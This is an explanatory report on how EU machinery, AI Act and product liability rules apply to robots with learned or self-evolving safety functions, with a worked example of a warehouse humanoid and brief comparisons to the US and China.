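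Annexes I and III together suggest that the dispute matters most for a network that a robot maker builds into its own product. Suppose the network detects people so that the robot can stop:

| System that detects people | Who assesses it if only learning in service counts | Who assesses it if earlier training counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed, built into the robot | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
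| Frozen network, built into the robot | Manufacturer | Notified body |
| Frozen network, sold separately | Notified body, until a harmonised standard covers it | Notified body |
| Network that learns in service | Notified body | Notified body |

Under the narrow reading, a robot maker could use a frozen network to find people and be the only one to check how often it misses them. That would be odd, because the law treats opacity as a reason for outside assessment.

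### Are home robots household appliances?

Article 2 excludes household appliances "intended for domestic use", such as robot vacuum cleaners, if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. Many home robots run on batteries below the low-voltage directive's minimum of 75 volts, but those with Wi-Fi fall under the radio directive, whose safety requirements apply at any voltage.

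It is less clear whether a household humanoid is an appliance, because the regulation does not define the word. The Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping jobs such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A humanoid that only did these jobs would fit that description, but one that helped someone out of bed would go beyond it. The article excludes household appliances but still covers electrically operated furniture. It makes no such exception for robots, which favours leaving home robots out of the regulation. The same humanoid would be covered if its maker sold it for use in hotels.

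Under the exclusion, a home robot would not need the outside assessment in Annex I, even if it went on learning. The strictest product duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, might not apply either. They apply only where another law already requires an outside assessment, and since July 2026 an assessment that concerns only radio interference does not count. The EU's general rules on consumer products would still apply to risks that the other laws leave out. These rules list a product's ability to learn as a factor in judging its safety, but they do not require anyone outside the company to test the robot before sale.

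The rules also exclude equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, though they may still cover a general-purpose humanoid hired for a show. At trade fairs and demonstrations, a company may display a robot that does not comply if a sign makes this clear and the organisers protect the spectators.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act classes some AI that protects people from machines as "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems must control the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents, among other duties. Originally, a self-learning safety system in a robot would have had to meet both these requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation.

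Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It will do this through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that the Parliament or the governments of the member states can block but not rewrite. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in their machines is safe.

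Industry argued that two sets of rules would duplicate work and raise costs. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) reports that the Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve product sectors and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied for the change. Only machinery got the exemption. Some requirements did overlap. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions for one year, while the AI Act requires a different kind of record for at least six months. But the AI Act already let companies combine much of this work, so the saving may be smaller than industry suggested.

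The European Trade Union Confederation's objection in Social Europe uses the example of an imagined forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The unions argue that no AI-specific law will cover such a system until 2028, and that standards cannot create a protection missing from the law. They also fear that the Commission will weaken the requirements when it transfers them.

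The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all other products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission is on time, workers beside machines will get equivalent protection on the same day, which weakens the complaint about delay. But manufacturers of other products can already read their requirements, while those for machinery do not exist yet.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions and limits what a machine may learn, so the unions overstate their case when they claim that the regulation has no equivalent duties. But it has nothing comparable on the quality of training data, and its duty to record decisions covers only self-evolving machines. If the forklift's network is frozen and the narrow reading is right, the law would not require the record that the unions want.

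The same dispute affects the requirements due in 2028, which will cover only AI that counts as high-risk. That usually depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment, so a frozen detector that doesn't need one could fall outside the new requirements too. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for deciding which systems are high-risk and say that a complete list is not feasible.

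### Who pays if a robot injures someone?

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. Software counts as a product, whether it is built in or sold separately.

A court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Normally, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company whose household robot learns to move dangerously fast is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe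 when sold.

A manufacturer that freezes the policy can still be liable, because a network that cannot recognise a crouching child may have been defective from the start. Learned policies could also make it hard to prove what went wrong, since nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The directive therefore lets a court presume a defect if the case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove and a defect seems likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions.

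The records required by the Machinery Regulation could help settle such cases, but their only purpose under the regulation is to show authorities that the machine complies. Mahler expects that other laws may require companies to disclose these records for other purposes.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to reduce their liability by also following the state of science and technology. For a robot that learns, this means keeping up with research on failures as well as published standards.

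### Standards for falling and for AI

ISO 10218 was not written for machines that need power to stay upright. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots of this kind, whether they balance on legs or wheels. It is planned for mid-2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Robots that follow it will be legally presumed safe only if Europe adopts it as a harmonised standard.

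Other standards deal with AI in safety functions. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, describes the properties and risks of such systems and the methods available for developing them, as IBF Solutions explains. It covers three uses:

- AI that performs a safety function, such as a network that detects people
- a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment controlled by AI
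- AI that helps engineers design a safety function

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I systems with existing safety standards. Class II systems need additional methods, such as further testing. Nobody has yet identified adequate methods for Class III systems. Sorting AI this way is more useful than treating it all alike, because a network with six settings presents very different problems from one with 55 billion.

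A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this information into requirements and guidance. It will still have to address the mistakes a frozen network makes when no part has failed. Performance levels do not measure these mistakes.

### The United States and China

Companies can sell warehouse and household robots in the US without federal safety approval. In workplaces, the main duty falls on employers, who must protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. OSHA also enforces general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs, but says it has no standards specifically for robotics. For household robots, companies must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. These duties apply whether a robot's policy is learned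 or programmed.

China relies more on national standards. Its Product Quality Law requires products that could endanger people to meet national or industry safety standards, or to be safe in general if no such standard exists. Some national standards are mandatory and others are recommended, so a published robot standard may not be binding. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a plan for humanoid robots that called for standards, testing facilities and better safety management. The plan was mainly about industrial development, with targets for technology and production, and did not set a safety test for learned policies.

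The European rules are unusual in requiring manufacturers to consider a machine's future learning before selling it. In the United States, much of the pressure on manufacturers comes after an injury, through recalls and lawsuits.

### A warehouse humanoid under these rules

Suppose a company starts selling a humanoid to European warehouses in February 2027. The robot is 1.8 m tall and moves boxes with a frozen learned policy. A laser scanner and a programmed safety controller, both already certified, stop it when someone comes close.

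The robot works in a warehouse rather than a home, so it falls under the Machinery Regulation. Because it moves without a driver, it must stay in a set zone or be able to detect obstacles, and a human supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. Its box-moving policy performs no safety function and its stop is programmed, so the regulation doesn't seem to require an outside assessment of the whole robot under either reading of "self-evolving". The company can do its own assessment and attach the CE mark.

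The stop is harder to design because Annex III normally requires cutting power to the motors once a machine has stopped, which would make this robot fall. It allows the power to stay on if the control system monitors the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger a protective movement such as sitting down.

These exceptions do not help if the battery fails, and Annex III also requires that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation. Where current technology cannot meet a requirement, the company has to come as close as it can. Here, the company would probably have to keep people beyond the robot's falling distance, which is at least 1.8 m.

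The company also has to check whether the stop is really programmed. Many humanoids learned to balance by reinforcement learning in simulation. If the safety controller orders the robot to sit and a learned policy carries out the movement, that policy helps protect the person nearby. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk, and sitting down safely appears to fit that definition. Because the balance policy is frozen, whether a notified body has to examine it would depend on how the disputed term is interpreted.

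In June the company releases a new version of the box-moving policy. If the company planned for such updates, and the robot's speed, load and reach stay within the limits it assessed, the update is not a substantial modification. The company still has to make sure the new policy cannot alter the scanner's settings or the safety controller. If the update also changes the safety software, the robot's log has to show the new version.

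If the robot later falls on a worker, the worker can claim against the manufacturer under the new liability rules. If the court found that the robot breached the stability requirement, it would presume the robot was defective. The worker would still have to show that the fall caused the injury, but would not have to explain what happened inside the network.
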